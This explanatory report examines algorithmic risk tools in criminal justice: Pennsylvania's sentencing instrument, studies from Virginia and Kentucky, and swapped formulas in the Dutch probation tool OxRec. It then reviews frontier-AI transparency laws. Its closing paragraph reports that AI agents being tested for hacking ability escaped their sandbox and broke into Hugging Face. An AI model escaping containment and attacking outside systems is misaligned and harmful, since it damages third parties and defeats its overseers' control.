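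The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing published its first draft in April 2015 and its fifth in July 2019, and scheduled 19 public hearings in that period. Its *Risk Assessment* web page lists 18 research documents from those years. The Commission published its accuracy figures and gave its data to a team of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University for an outside review. PATTERN also went through public comment before staff began to use it, but that took months rather than years.

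Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, counts more than 100 pieces of testimony from 2017 to 2019, nearly all negative, from civil liberties groups, academics, community organizations and probation officers. The Commission responded by removing parts of the tool one by one.

| | Earlier drafts | Adopted tool |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as reoffending | A new arrest, or a return to prison for breaking supervision rules | A new conviction |
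| Number of scales | Ten: nine for different levels of offense seriousness, one for crimes against a person | One |
| Where high risk starts (on a scale of 0 to 18) | 10 points | 12 points |
| What the judge sees | The person's risk factors, risk category and reoffending rates | A note recommending more information |

The first change, Pennsylvania's switch from arrests to convictions, addressed the complaint that arrests depend on whom the police stop. The Commission's *Proposed 7th Edition Sentencing Guidelines, Amendment 4; Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2017) had relied on arrests, though staff were already removing those that a minor court had dismissed. In 2024, PATTERN's reviewers were still waiting for the data they needed to consider the same change.

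The ten scales come from the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018). By then, the Commission had dropped the high-risk label for crimes against a person because many people with the label did not commit such a crime. The Carnegie Mellon students advised it to drop that scale altogether and to raise the high-risk cut-point, and it agreed to both. The higher cut-point reduced the share of people labeled high-risk from about 16% to just under 5%.

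The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing rejected the students' other two recommendations. One was to stop using the high-risk label, because 48% of the people their analysis counted as high-risk did not reoffend. The Commission replied in its *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) that the tool had correctly identified as high-risk 77% of the people who did reoffend.

Both figures come from a table that splits 45,852 people into two groups of nearly equal size, low and high, with no middle group, so neither describes the label the tool would have given people. About a third of them reoffended. If only 16% of people are labeled high-risk, the label can identify at most 47% of those who reoffend, even if everyone given that label reoffends. If 5% are labeled high-risk, the maximum is 15%. Readers can check this because the Commission published the table.

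The students also wanted to remove gender, which adds one point for men. The Commission calculated that removing it would raise the share of women rated high-risk from 7.9% to 14.0%, although women reoffended less often than men (26% against 35%). It kept gender, age and juvenile record in the tool despite the objections.

The Pennsylvania Bar Association's objections led to the most consequential change. Its delegates voted unanimously against the tool, and the association added that judges had no need to see the risk results if the purpose was to prompt fuller reports on defendants. The Commission's earlier drafts would have given judges a summary with the risk factors and reoffending rates. Although it had described its approach as "complete transparency," the Commission accepted the association's suggestion and removed the summary.

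Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general* puts the words "Additional Information Recommended" on the judge's form for anyone at low or high risk. People at typical risk (scores of 5 to 11) get no recommendation. A scoring error that changed a 4 to a 5 would therefore remove the note, but one that changed a 3 to a 13 would leave the form unchanged. On the Commission's figures, low-risk people outnumber high-risk people by more than three to one, so a judge who read the note as a warning would usually be wrong.

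### Why Pennsylvania judges ignored the tool

The Commission adopted the tool by a vote of seven to two in September 2019, and courts began using it in July 2020. Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology* required the Commission to publish the tool's effects on sentencing patterns and race after the first year, and to revalidate the tool every three years.

According to Pruss, the Commission's initial analysis in 2021 found that the tool had no effect on sentencing and that judges ordered presentence reports at the same rate as before. The tool's first year of use fell during the pandemic, which disrupted the courts and could have hidden a small effect. But Pruss's own evidence also suggests that the tool had no effect.

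Pruss interviewed 23 people, including 15 criminal court judges in five counties that ranged from Philadelphia to York. Two people from a group that campaigns against life sentences, one of them formerly incarcerated, helped write the questions. Only two judges said they regularly looked at the tool's recommendation, and neither could remember it ever affecting whether they ordered a report.

Pruss approached 86 judges and thinks those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk assessment than most. If so, judges across the state may use the tool even less. Pruss also discloses a record of activism against such technology, which is a reason to read the conclusions with some care. The Commission, however, had little motive to report that its own tool had failed.

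The judges' main complaint was that the tool wasn't useful. It was supposed to prompt them to order reports that would help them find people for alternative sentences, but they already had settled habits. Some ordered a report after every trial, some only in serious cases, and some almost never. Nearly half didn't find the reports helpful, partly because they could learn much of the same information by talking to the defendant.

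Many judges also knew little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check whether the county used the tool. The Commission had planned six months of training starting in January 2020, but the pandemic derailed it.

General distrust mattered less. About half of the judges worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, and some raised racial bias, but most said they wanted more data at sentencing. One asked to see the math behind the tool, unaware that the Commission had put years of it on its website.

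Some judges who liked risk assessment preferred a more detailed tool from Ohio, which probation officers in their counties already used in presentence reports. But judges told Pruss that these reports seldom changed a sentence.

Pruss also describes two side effects the tool might have had if judges had followed it. Low-risk defendants with minor charges might have waited in jail for 60 days or more for a presentence report that was supposed to keep them out of prison. The reports would also have added work for probation offices. The Commission expected its proposal to call for about 9,750 assessments a year, and the legislature provided no money for them. One probation officer had feared a surge in cases and was relieved that it never came.

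Pruss concludes that risk assessment tools use up scarce resources and have not shown benefits. The Pennsylvania evidence supports this for that state's tool, but it can't show what judges would have done with the 2018 version, because the Commission removed the score before any judge could see it.

Public drafting changed the tool before anyone was scored. Hannah Sassaman, a Philadelphia organizer who had fought the tool, said the adopted version would be "considerably less damaging." Nobody can measure how many people the earlier drafts would have harmed or helped.

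The tool still appears to be in force. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's bill *HB1799* (2019) would have repealed the mandate, but the mandate remains in the 2026 statutes. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing still lists the tool on its risk assessment page, and its *Reports and Publications* includes a revalidation of the tool.

### Virginia: scores that moved some sentences

Virginia built risk scores into its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, the guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison if the score was below a cutoff. For sex offenders, a score above a cutoff raised the top of the recommended sentence range. Judges could disregard either recommendation.

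The tool was a points worksheet attached to the guidelines, so a lawyer could check a client's total, as Dana's lawyer could. The worksheet only ranked people, so the judge could not see from it how often those with a given score reoffended.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured how much the scores mattered by comparing similar people on either side of the cutoffs. California's reports lack this comparison.

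Nonviolent offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer. The scores clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion got it.

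Stevenson and Doleac estimated the tool's overall effect by comparing how outcomes changed after it was introduced for defendants who were eligible for a score and those who weren't. If sentences fell only for the eligible group, the tool was probably the cause. They found almost no overall change for nonviolent offenders, because judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and these changes roughly canceled out.

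Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *Online Appendix*, found no reliable sign that that swap reduced crime, as it should have if it put the riskiest people in prison. They estimate that the share of people with a new felony conviction within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 19%. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 1.8, so a large reduction is very unlikely.

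Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) again finds no detectable gain in public safety and no drop in incarceration.

### Young defendants and racial gaps

Judges' treatment of young people explains part of this result. Being young raises a person's risk score because young people reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Defendants classed as young received sentences about 23% shorter than those of older defendants with the same risk score, recommended guideline sentence and judge, according to the appendix.

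The tool still led to harsher punishment for young defendants. Relative to older defendants, those under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated after it was introduced, and their sentences grew by 12%. Judges prevented most of the potential harm by departing from the tool's recommendations. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation of judges following every recommendation, the relative increases were 15 percentage points in incarceration and 53% in sentence length.

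Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than those of other defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. They also had higher scores on average, although the tool did not use race. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial gaps in sentencing, but they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to those of others. The gaps did widen in the courts where the low-risk label seemed to influence judges most.

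For sex offenders, the tool had the opposite effect from what officials wanted. The guidelines allowed the score only to lengthen sentences, yet average sentences fell after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges could point to a low score to defend themselves against public anger if they were lenient with someone who then committed another crime. This is only a hypothesis, but many of the judges they interviewed described public pressure of this kind.

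The tool was not very accurate, with an AUC of only 0.58. Stevenson and Doleac built an alternative using machine learning and far more data, including race, but its AUC was only 0.59. They attributed the low figures to the narrow group of people Virginia scored, all convicted of fairly minor nonviolent felonies. A public audit of the weights could hardly have improved the predictions much. All these estimates describe a tool that Virginia replaced after fiscal year 2013.

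Brandon Garrett and John Monahan studied Virginia sentencing data and surveyed the state's judges for their 2020 article *Judging Risk*. According to Pruss's summary, the judges differed widely in their attitudes toward risk assessment, how well they understood it, and whether and how they followed it. Two people with the same score could therefore benefit from it very differently, depending on who sentenced them.

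### Kentucky: an effect that faded

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. The state later adopted the PSA, whose point values are public.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. After the law took effect, judges substantially changed how they set bail, but the share of people released before trial rose only slightly. Missed court dates and new crimes before trial also rose. Judges then drifted back toward their old habits, and the changes eroded, including the small gain in releases.

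The two main studies seem to disagree about race. Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial gaps in detention once she accounted for regional differences in trends within the state. The economist Alex Albright found that recommendations for lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others.

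Both can be right. Suppose two counties each release half of their defendants, whatever their race. The first has 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and the second has 50 of each. A new law recommends more releases. Judges in the first county raise their release rate to 70% for both groups, while judges in the second ignore the law. Across the two counties, 63% of white defendants and 53% of Black defendants are now released. A researcher would find a gap of about ten points in the combined data but no gap within either county.

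Pruss, citing an earlier version of Albright's study, gives the less innocent explanation that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Under either explanation, the scores could be correct and the results still unequal, and reading the point table would not reveal the cause.

### Scores as justification

The averages in these studies don't show what a judge was thinking when a decision matched a score. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four criminal courts and found that they used scores selectively, to justify their decisions.

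Interviews can't establish how often this happens, but it would account for much of what the studies in this section found, such as the leniency for sex offenders in Virginia. It also fits the case of Eric Loomis, whose judge said the score reinforced his own view.

A judge who uses scores this way may mention one in court without being influenced by it. Counting these mentions in transcripts, as Justice Abrahamson's proposal in Wisconsin would have allowed, would therefore overstate the scores' influence. The cutoff test in Virginia avoids this problem because it relies only on what judges did.

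### What a wrong score costs when judges can ignore it

If judges often set scores aside, errors in the scores should do less harm, and correcting them should help less. Based on Virginia's figures, if a clerk's error pushed 100 nonviolent defendants from just below the cutoff to just above it, judges would incarcerate about 6 more of them than they would have with the correct scores. If judges always followed the recommendation, all 100 would lose their diversion. Fixing the error would therefore help about 6 people in Virginia, and it might help nobody in Pennsylvania, where judges barely looked at the form.

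This reasoning holds for an average judge, but judges may differ in how much they use the score. An effect of 6 points could mean that every judge gives the score a little weight, or that one judge in ten follows it 60% of the time when it matters and the rest ignore it. In the second case, the error would do serious harm to anyone sentenced by a judge who follows the score. Virginia was probably somewhere in between, since Stevenson and Doleac found some courts much more responsive than others.

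If a judge cites high scores to justify jail but ignores low ones, errors that raise scores will also hurt defendants, with no offsetting benefit from errors that lower them. And if judges are more willing to act on a low score when the defendant is white, as the evidence from Kentucky and Virginia suggests, then correcting a score from high to low would tend to help a white defendant more than a Black one.

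The inference does not hold where a risk level decides eligibility by rule, as with PATTERN credits or the Wisconsin reentry program that turns away people with low COMPAS scores. In those cases, a correction that moves someone across the cutoff changes their eligibility. This is one reason the repairs to PATTERN mattered more than similar repairs to a sentencing tool would have.

Officials may rarely override a tool even when they are formally free to do so. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a study of immigration detention, notes that Virginia judges overrode 57% of their tool's recommendations for diversion. Officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that detains immigrants, almost never overrode their tool when it recommended detention. The study suggests this may be because officers have less independence than judges. If a wrong weight caused the immigration tool to recommend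 detention, nearly everyone affected could be detained.

A score can also hurt someone without changing the final decision. The Pennsylvania defendant who waits 60 days in jail for a report loses those days even if the judge ignores the report. A prosecutor may offer a worse plea deal to someone with a high score, and the judge may never learn that the score was the reason.

The scores' influence on judges faded in both Virginia and Kentucky, so mistakes do the most damage in a tool's first years and should be corrected early. California's law allows three years between validations, and by then many judges may have returned to their old habits. Pennsylvania's critics examined the tool before courts used it, which was the right time to find its faults, but the version that resulted gave judges almost nothing to use.

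## The Netherlands: errors in the probation tool OxRec

The Dutch probation service required its officers to use a risk assessment tool called OxRec. When the service adopted the tool in 2018, two of its formulas were swapped in the software. The developers had published the correct formulas in an open-access scientific journal, but the swap came to light only when government inspectors examined the source code in 2025.

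### How probation officers used it

OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) estimates the chance that a suspect or convicted person will commit a new offense within one year and within two. It gives one percentage for any offense and another for violent offenses, then converts each into a risk level. For any offense, medium risk starts at 30% and high risk at 50%. For violent offenses, these levels start at 10% and 30%.

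Researchers at the University of Oxford built OxRec in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons. The Dutch version uses 13 facts, including age, sex, criminal history, work, income, drug use and a neighborhood score. Before the Dutch launch, the developers tested the tool on 15,401 people from the Netherlands. It ranked them by risk less accurately than it had ranked the Swedish prisoners (an AUC of 0.68 against 0.75) and greatly overestimated their risk. The developers lowered everyone's estimate in the same way but kept the Swedish weights.

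The Netherlands has three probation organizations, which advise prosecutors and judges on suspects, convicted people and prisoners. An officer interviews the person, collects records and completes OxRec last. The software then shows the result and immediately prompts the officer to enter their own judgment of the risk. Officers may depart from OxRec's result if they give reasons.

Probation officers used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a report by the Justice and Security Inspectorate, which oversees the probation service. The officer's judgment matched OxRec's risk level 78% of the time. As with the judges in San Francisco, that agreement doesn't show how much the tool influenced the officers. But some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed said they gave OxRec as much weight as their own assessment and sometimes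 let it decide doubtful cases.

The OxRec result also reaches the court, because the probation officer's report includes the percentage and the risk level. By July 2025 the inspectors had found 97 published judgments that cited OxRec, but Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings. The justice ministry's internal note *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) acknowledges that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial.

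### What was public

OxRec was already more open than COMPAS has ever been. The developers published the original model in 2016 and the Dutch version, with its weights and formulas, in 2019, so anyone could look up how much drug use adds to a person's total score.

The Dutch government also runs a public register of the algorithms its agencies use, but OxRec was missing from it during the 2025 inspection. The probation service promised to add it by the end of that year. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* entry describes the 13 questions, gives the cut-points and links to the 2019 study. It was last changed on February 16, 2026, four days after the Inspectorate published its findings, but it doesn't mention the software errors.

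Registration does not seem to have been legally required. The inspectors found that the probation service had broken European privacy law by not assessing the privacy risks of its tools, but they cited no law against leaving OxRec out of the register. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported in December that the Dutch benefits office, too, had still not registered an algorithm it had used since 2022.

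### The warning in 2020

In June 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a law professor at Maastricht University, published a critique of OxRec in a Dutch law journal. He objected that the neighborhood score could stand in for ethnicity, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. He also argued that the tool's users had to accept wide margins of error. According to Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec*, he argued that nobody knew whether OxRec amounted to ethnic profiling, so it would be better to stop using it for the time being.

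The probation service replied that the Dutch version did not ask about ethnicity. It had dropped the original question about migration background before the launch. Sander Dekker, the minister responsible, defended the tool in August 2020 in written answers to a member of parliament, *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2020). He said that the neighborhood score measured social and economic status rather than ethnicity. Neither reply addressed Van Dijck's point that social and economic status can stand in for ethnicity.

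Dekker also cited the free scientific articles as evidence that the tool was transparent. By then, the software had been using the wrong formulas for about two years. Van Dijck had studied the published research, where he could find a questionable factor but not a programming error.

His critique still had an effect, though a slow one. The concerns about discriminatory factors in OxRec were among the Inspectorate's reasons for investigating the probation service's algorithms first.

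### Three faults in the software

From January to October 2025, the inspectors read OxRec's source code, its design document and the software's version history. They also interviewed staff who built and used it. They found three faults, all of which had been there since the launch:

1. OxRec has one formula for people in custody and another for everyone else. The software used each for the wrong group, so it overestimated the risk of people who were not in custody and underestimated the risk of those who were.
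2. It treated people who had spent less than six months in custody as if they had not been in custody at all.
3. For the chance of any new offense, it gave drug use a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571.

The first two faults canceled out for people with short stays. The software put them in the wrong group, then used the wrong formula for that group, which was the right one for them. The probation service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's letter to parliament about the findings. The service also made other changes, which the letter doesn't specify. If the service left the six-month rule in place, the correction caused people with short stays to start getting the wrong formula.

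The error in the weight for drug use matters less. OxRec is a Cox regression, a standard statistical method for estimating how likely an event is over time. In this model, an error of this size would turn a 40% risk into about 38%.

### Why the published formula did not expose the swap

A simplified version of the calculation shows how the error stayed hidden. In a Cox model, the chance of reoffending is

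chance = 1 − *S*^(*e*^*x*)

where *x* is the total of the person's weights and *S* is the share of people with a total of 0 who do not reoffend. Suppose *S* is 0.70 for people in custody and 0.80 for everyone else. These figures are invented, as is Sam, a suspect awaiting trial at home whose weights add up to 0.4.

1. The developers publish both formulas. Both are correct, and any statistician who checks the article will agree.
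2. A programmer copies them into the probation service's software but attaches each to the wrong group.
3. The probation officer enters 13 correct answers about Sam.
4. The software should use 0.80, which gives 28%, a low risk. It uses 0.70 and gives 41%, a medium risk.
5. The judge reads "41%, medium" in the officer's report. That is a perfectly ordinary result, and nothing on the page shows which formula produced it.

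As in Dana's case, an outsider could catch the error only by running a real person's answers through the published formula and comparing the result with the software's.

In principle, very few comparisons would have been enough to reveal OxRec's errors. The inspectors found that its percentage was wrong for every possible set of answers, although rounding sometimes hid the difference. By contrast, the scoring errors in the federal prison tool PATTERN changed few people's risk levels, and some of those errors were in the published tables.

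But hardly anyone had everything needed for the comparison. Researchers had the formula but not individual people's answers or results. Probation officers had the answers and results, but the software didn't show them the weights or how much each answer had contributed. (The three tools they used for men accused or convicted of sex offenses did show the points for each answer, and the inspectors found no scoring errors in those.) A defense lawyer had the percentage and could look up the formula, but would still have needed the 13 answers, a definition for each, some statistical training and a reason to doubt a respected university's tool.

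The developers' validation could not have caught the error either, because it tested the formula on records from 2011 and 2012, before the probation service had installed the software. The inspectors blamed the service for not testing its software well enough.

### How many scores were wrong

To measure the effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. For each one, they calculated the risk both as the developers intended and as the probation service's software did.

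| Risk level given by the probation service's version | Any new offense | Violent offense |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

OxRec's estimate of the risk of any new offense was too low in 75% of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where it was too high, the average error was 6.2 points. These errors are larger than the differences officers were taught to take seriously. A training podcast suggested that an officer who disagreed with a low result should check whether it was one or two points short of medium.

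The Inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) said in its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), that OxRec had misjudged the risk in "approximately a quarter" of the recommendations. Its report doesn't support that claim. The report's figure, 21%, is a share of possible answer combinations, not of real people, so a rare combination counts as much as a common one.

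Some of the 21% did not come from software errors. The probation service left migration background out of the Dutch version to avoid discrimination, and left out severe mental illness, such as psychosis, because the Dutch data did not include it. The inspectors' "correct" scores include both factors, as the original tool does. If the simulation gave each possible answer equal weight, half of its simulated people had a severe mental illness. According to Seena Fazel, one of the tool's developers, the real share is no more than 3% in comparable groups. Leaving out that factor always lowers the estimate for people with such an illness, so the simulation probably exaggerates how often OxRec underestimated risk.

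Fazel told NL Times (*Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending*, 2026) that the Inspectorate had overstated the problem. His team simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference of about 1 percent in predicted risk. Even if accurate, that average may mislead, because a swap raises some people's scores and lowers others'. If half of a group gets 10 points too many and the other half 10 too few, the average difference can be zero. The article doesn't explain how he calculated the average.

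Fazel is right that the programming errors were not the developers' fault. He also rejected the Inspectorate's criticism that OxRec relies on old Swedish data, because his team had adapted the model for the Netherlands. But the adaptation only lowered the overall level of the estimates. The weights, which determine how people rank against each other, still come from the Swedish data. The probation service also defines 11 of the 13 facts differently from the original study. For example, it counts volunteering and caring for children as work, while the Swedish data counted only paid work.

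Nobody seems to have rescored the real cases with the correct formulas, which would be the most useful calculation. The service has the data to do this, since the inspectors pointed out that it could have retrained the tool on records collected since 2018.

### Seven months to the pause

The inspectors told the probation service's directors about their first findings in July 2025. The service stopped using OxRec on February 12, 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have used it about 25,000 times in between, though the swap had been corrected for part of that time.

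A member of parliament asked why the service had not stopped using OxRec sooner. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), State Secretary Van Bruggen answered that officers first needed new working arrangements to maintain the quality of their advice, and that an earlier pause had not been considered possible. This is hard to accept in full, because the interim method is the officers' existing structured assessment, with a colleague checking the result in place of OxRec, and it doesn't obviously take seven months to set up. The Inspectorate had also accepted, without examining it, the service's view that an immediate stop would seriously disrupt its work.

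The government does not plan to review past cases. The state secretary at the time of the report, A.C.L. Rutte, wrote to parliament that he regretted the errors but that it was impossible to establish whether officers would have given different advice without them. He argued that advice rests on human judgment, which nobody can reconstruct afterward. Van Bruggen repeated this three weeks later.

The argument is sound for a single case, but the service could still review all the scores, identify the people whose risk level was wrong, and tell them or their lawyers. People still serving a sentence or under supervision could then ask for a new assessment. Researchers could also estimate the average effect on advice by comparing people just above and just below a cut-point, as Stevenson and Doleac did in Virginia.

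Another member asked whether there were known cases of people who had been punished too harshly because of an algorithm's estimate. Van Bruggen answered no in *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), but nobody has looked for such cases, so the answer is weak evidence that there were none. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that Jessica Westerik, the director of the largest probation organization, could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, though she thought it very unlikely. Neither state secretary mentioned compensation.

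The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid wants the probation service to resume using OxRec after a full check of the software, a privacy assessment and a study of possible discrimination. Parliament was due to receive an update in autumn 2026, but it is unclear whether that happened. In February the register listed the tool as "in development."

### What it would cost to remove neighborhood and income

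The Inspectorate agreed with Van Dijck about the neighborhood score and had the same objection to income. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classifies both as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. It allows an agency to use such factors only under strict conditions, including proof that they substantially improve the tool and that no reasonable alternative exists. The probation service had never tested this, so the Inspectorate concluded that the current use of both factors was prohibited. The Inspectorate did not measure whether OxRec overestimates the risk of people with a migration background, and apparently nobody else has either.

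Two arguments made in defense of the neighborhood score undermine each other. In 2020 the probation service and Fazel wrote that the score has minimal impact, changing a person's result by an average of 0 to 2 percent. The same summer, Dekker told parliament that it makes the estimates more reliable. If the effect is that small, the service could probably drop the score without losing much accuracy, and could already switch the score off for people who were homeless or in detention. A larger effect would give the service a better reason to keep the score but would also increase the risk of discrimination. Even a small effect can move someone from low to medium risk by raising their result from 29% to 30%.

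Van Bruggen has defended the two factors more cautiously. She confirmed that neighborhood, income and education are statistically associated with reoffending, and that ignoring such factors could make the estimates less realistic. She said the service would remove a factor only if it led to unjustified discrimination. But a factor associated with reoffending doesn't necessarily improve the prediction. People in poor neighborhoods may reoffend more because more of them are unemployed or have drug problems, and OxRec already counts both.

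Testing this requires fitting the model again on Dutch data without the two factors, then comparing its AUC and predicted rates with those of the full version. Deleting the two questions from the existing software would be a mistake, because the other weights were calculated with them included. The same kind of error caused the Dutch version to underestimate the risk of people with psychosis.

### Is OxRec an AI system?

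The inspection also started a legal dispute about the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and sets strict rules for high-risk AI systems. The Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person. The Inspectorate considers OxRec legal because an officer makes the final judgment, but classifies it as high-risk, a category that explicitly includes systems that help law enforcement assess the risk of reoffending.

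All of this depends on whether OxRec is AI. The probation service said it is not, because it doesn't keep learning while in use. But the Act doesn't require that; it says only that an AI system "may" adapt after its launch. The Inspectorate reasoned that OxRec is AI because a computer derived its weights from Swedish records in which the outcomes were known, which is how supervised machine learning works. It decided that the three sex-offense tools, including the Static-99R, are not AI because people devised their scoring rules.

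*Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) finds the Inspectorate too confident that the AI Act covers OxRec but not the Static-99R. The paper accepts that the Inspectorate's argument about OxRec is plausible and fits the European Commission's guidelines. But those guidelines are not binding, and a court could require more than a method from the 1970s in which people choose the factors and the computer only calculates the weights. Researchers also used statistics to develop the Static-99R, so a broad definition of AI might include it. The exception for rules written by people seems to be meant for simple software, such as a program that sorts a customer database.

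Bijlsma and colleagues warn that a broad definition could bring ordinary statistics in schools, banks and hospitals under the Act, while a narrow one could exclude tools that affect a person's liberty, even though the Act lists that use as high-risk. The EU's Court of Justice will eventually have to decide.

If OxRec is a high-risk system, the probation service will have to manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs, ensure human oversight and show that it is accurate and robust. Documentation alone would not have exposed the swapped formulas, because the code could differ from the documented design. Logs would help more if they recorded each person's answers along with the result, since an auditor could then recalculate the scores.

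The Inspectorate gives August 2, 2030 as the deadline for most of these duties, because OxRec was already in use when the Act took effect. Only the duty to train staff to use AI responsibly applies now. The deadline could come sooner if OxRec's design changes significantly, since that can end the Act's grace period for existing systems. Retraining OxRec on Dutch data, as the Inspectorate recommends, might count as such a change.

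## Transparency laws for the most capable AI models

Lawyers can argue over whether OxRec counts as AI, but the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude clearly do. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for these models, and California and New York have passed laws that cover only the most capable ones. The state laws address much larger harms than a wrong risk score. California's law concerns "catastrophic" risks, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

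### What developers must disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers who use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most duties:

1. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it.
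2. With each new model, they must publish a report that summarizes their risk assessment and says how far outside evaluators took part.
3. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.
4. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days.

The law lets developers decide what these documents contain. According to the committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standard and only requires companies to explain whether and how they manage the risks. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the documents. Companies may also redact trade secrets, which Idaho's law forbids for pretrial tools. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including misleading statements about compliance.

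New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after an understanding that legislators would narrow it, and signed those amendments in March 2026. According to Davis Polk, a law firm, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, file disclosures with the state and report safety incidents. The main difference from California's law is that New York's creates a new office in the state's financial regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the regulator has broad power to write rules, so New York could eventually specify what a framework must contain.

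The EU's duties apply to more companies. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers who train a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice written by independent experts. Signatories agree to have outsiders evaluate their models in most cases, to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they set themselves.

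These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026 (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act's rules for high-risk systems, the category that covers offender risk tools, will start in December 2027 at the earliest.

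| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework | Summary of training data; most safety documents go only to the AI Office |
| Incident reports | To the state, within 15 days | To the state | To the AI Office |
| Outside review | None required | None required | AI Office may evaluate models; code calls for outside evaluators |
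| Proof of safety before release | No | No | No, but signatories must judge the risks acceptable |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A large company can face much higher fines in the EU than in California. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million in the EU, but it would have to commit 600 violations in California to owe that much.

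### SB 53's first year

The major AI developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the Cal OES web page where developers file their reports. The law added a legal duty to keep the promises in those frameworks.

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project invoked that duty against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The group accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the safeguards applied only under narrower conditions, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous." It is unclear whether the Attorney General pursued the complaint.

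The dispute exposes a weakness in the law. Each company writes the framework it must follow, and a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. California's counties had similar freedom when they could choose the scale for judging their pretrial tools after seeing the results.

A far more serious case came in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off some safety filters to get an accurate result. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

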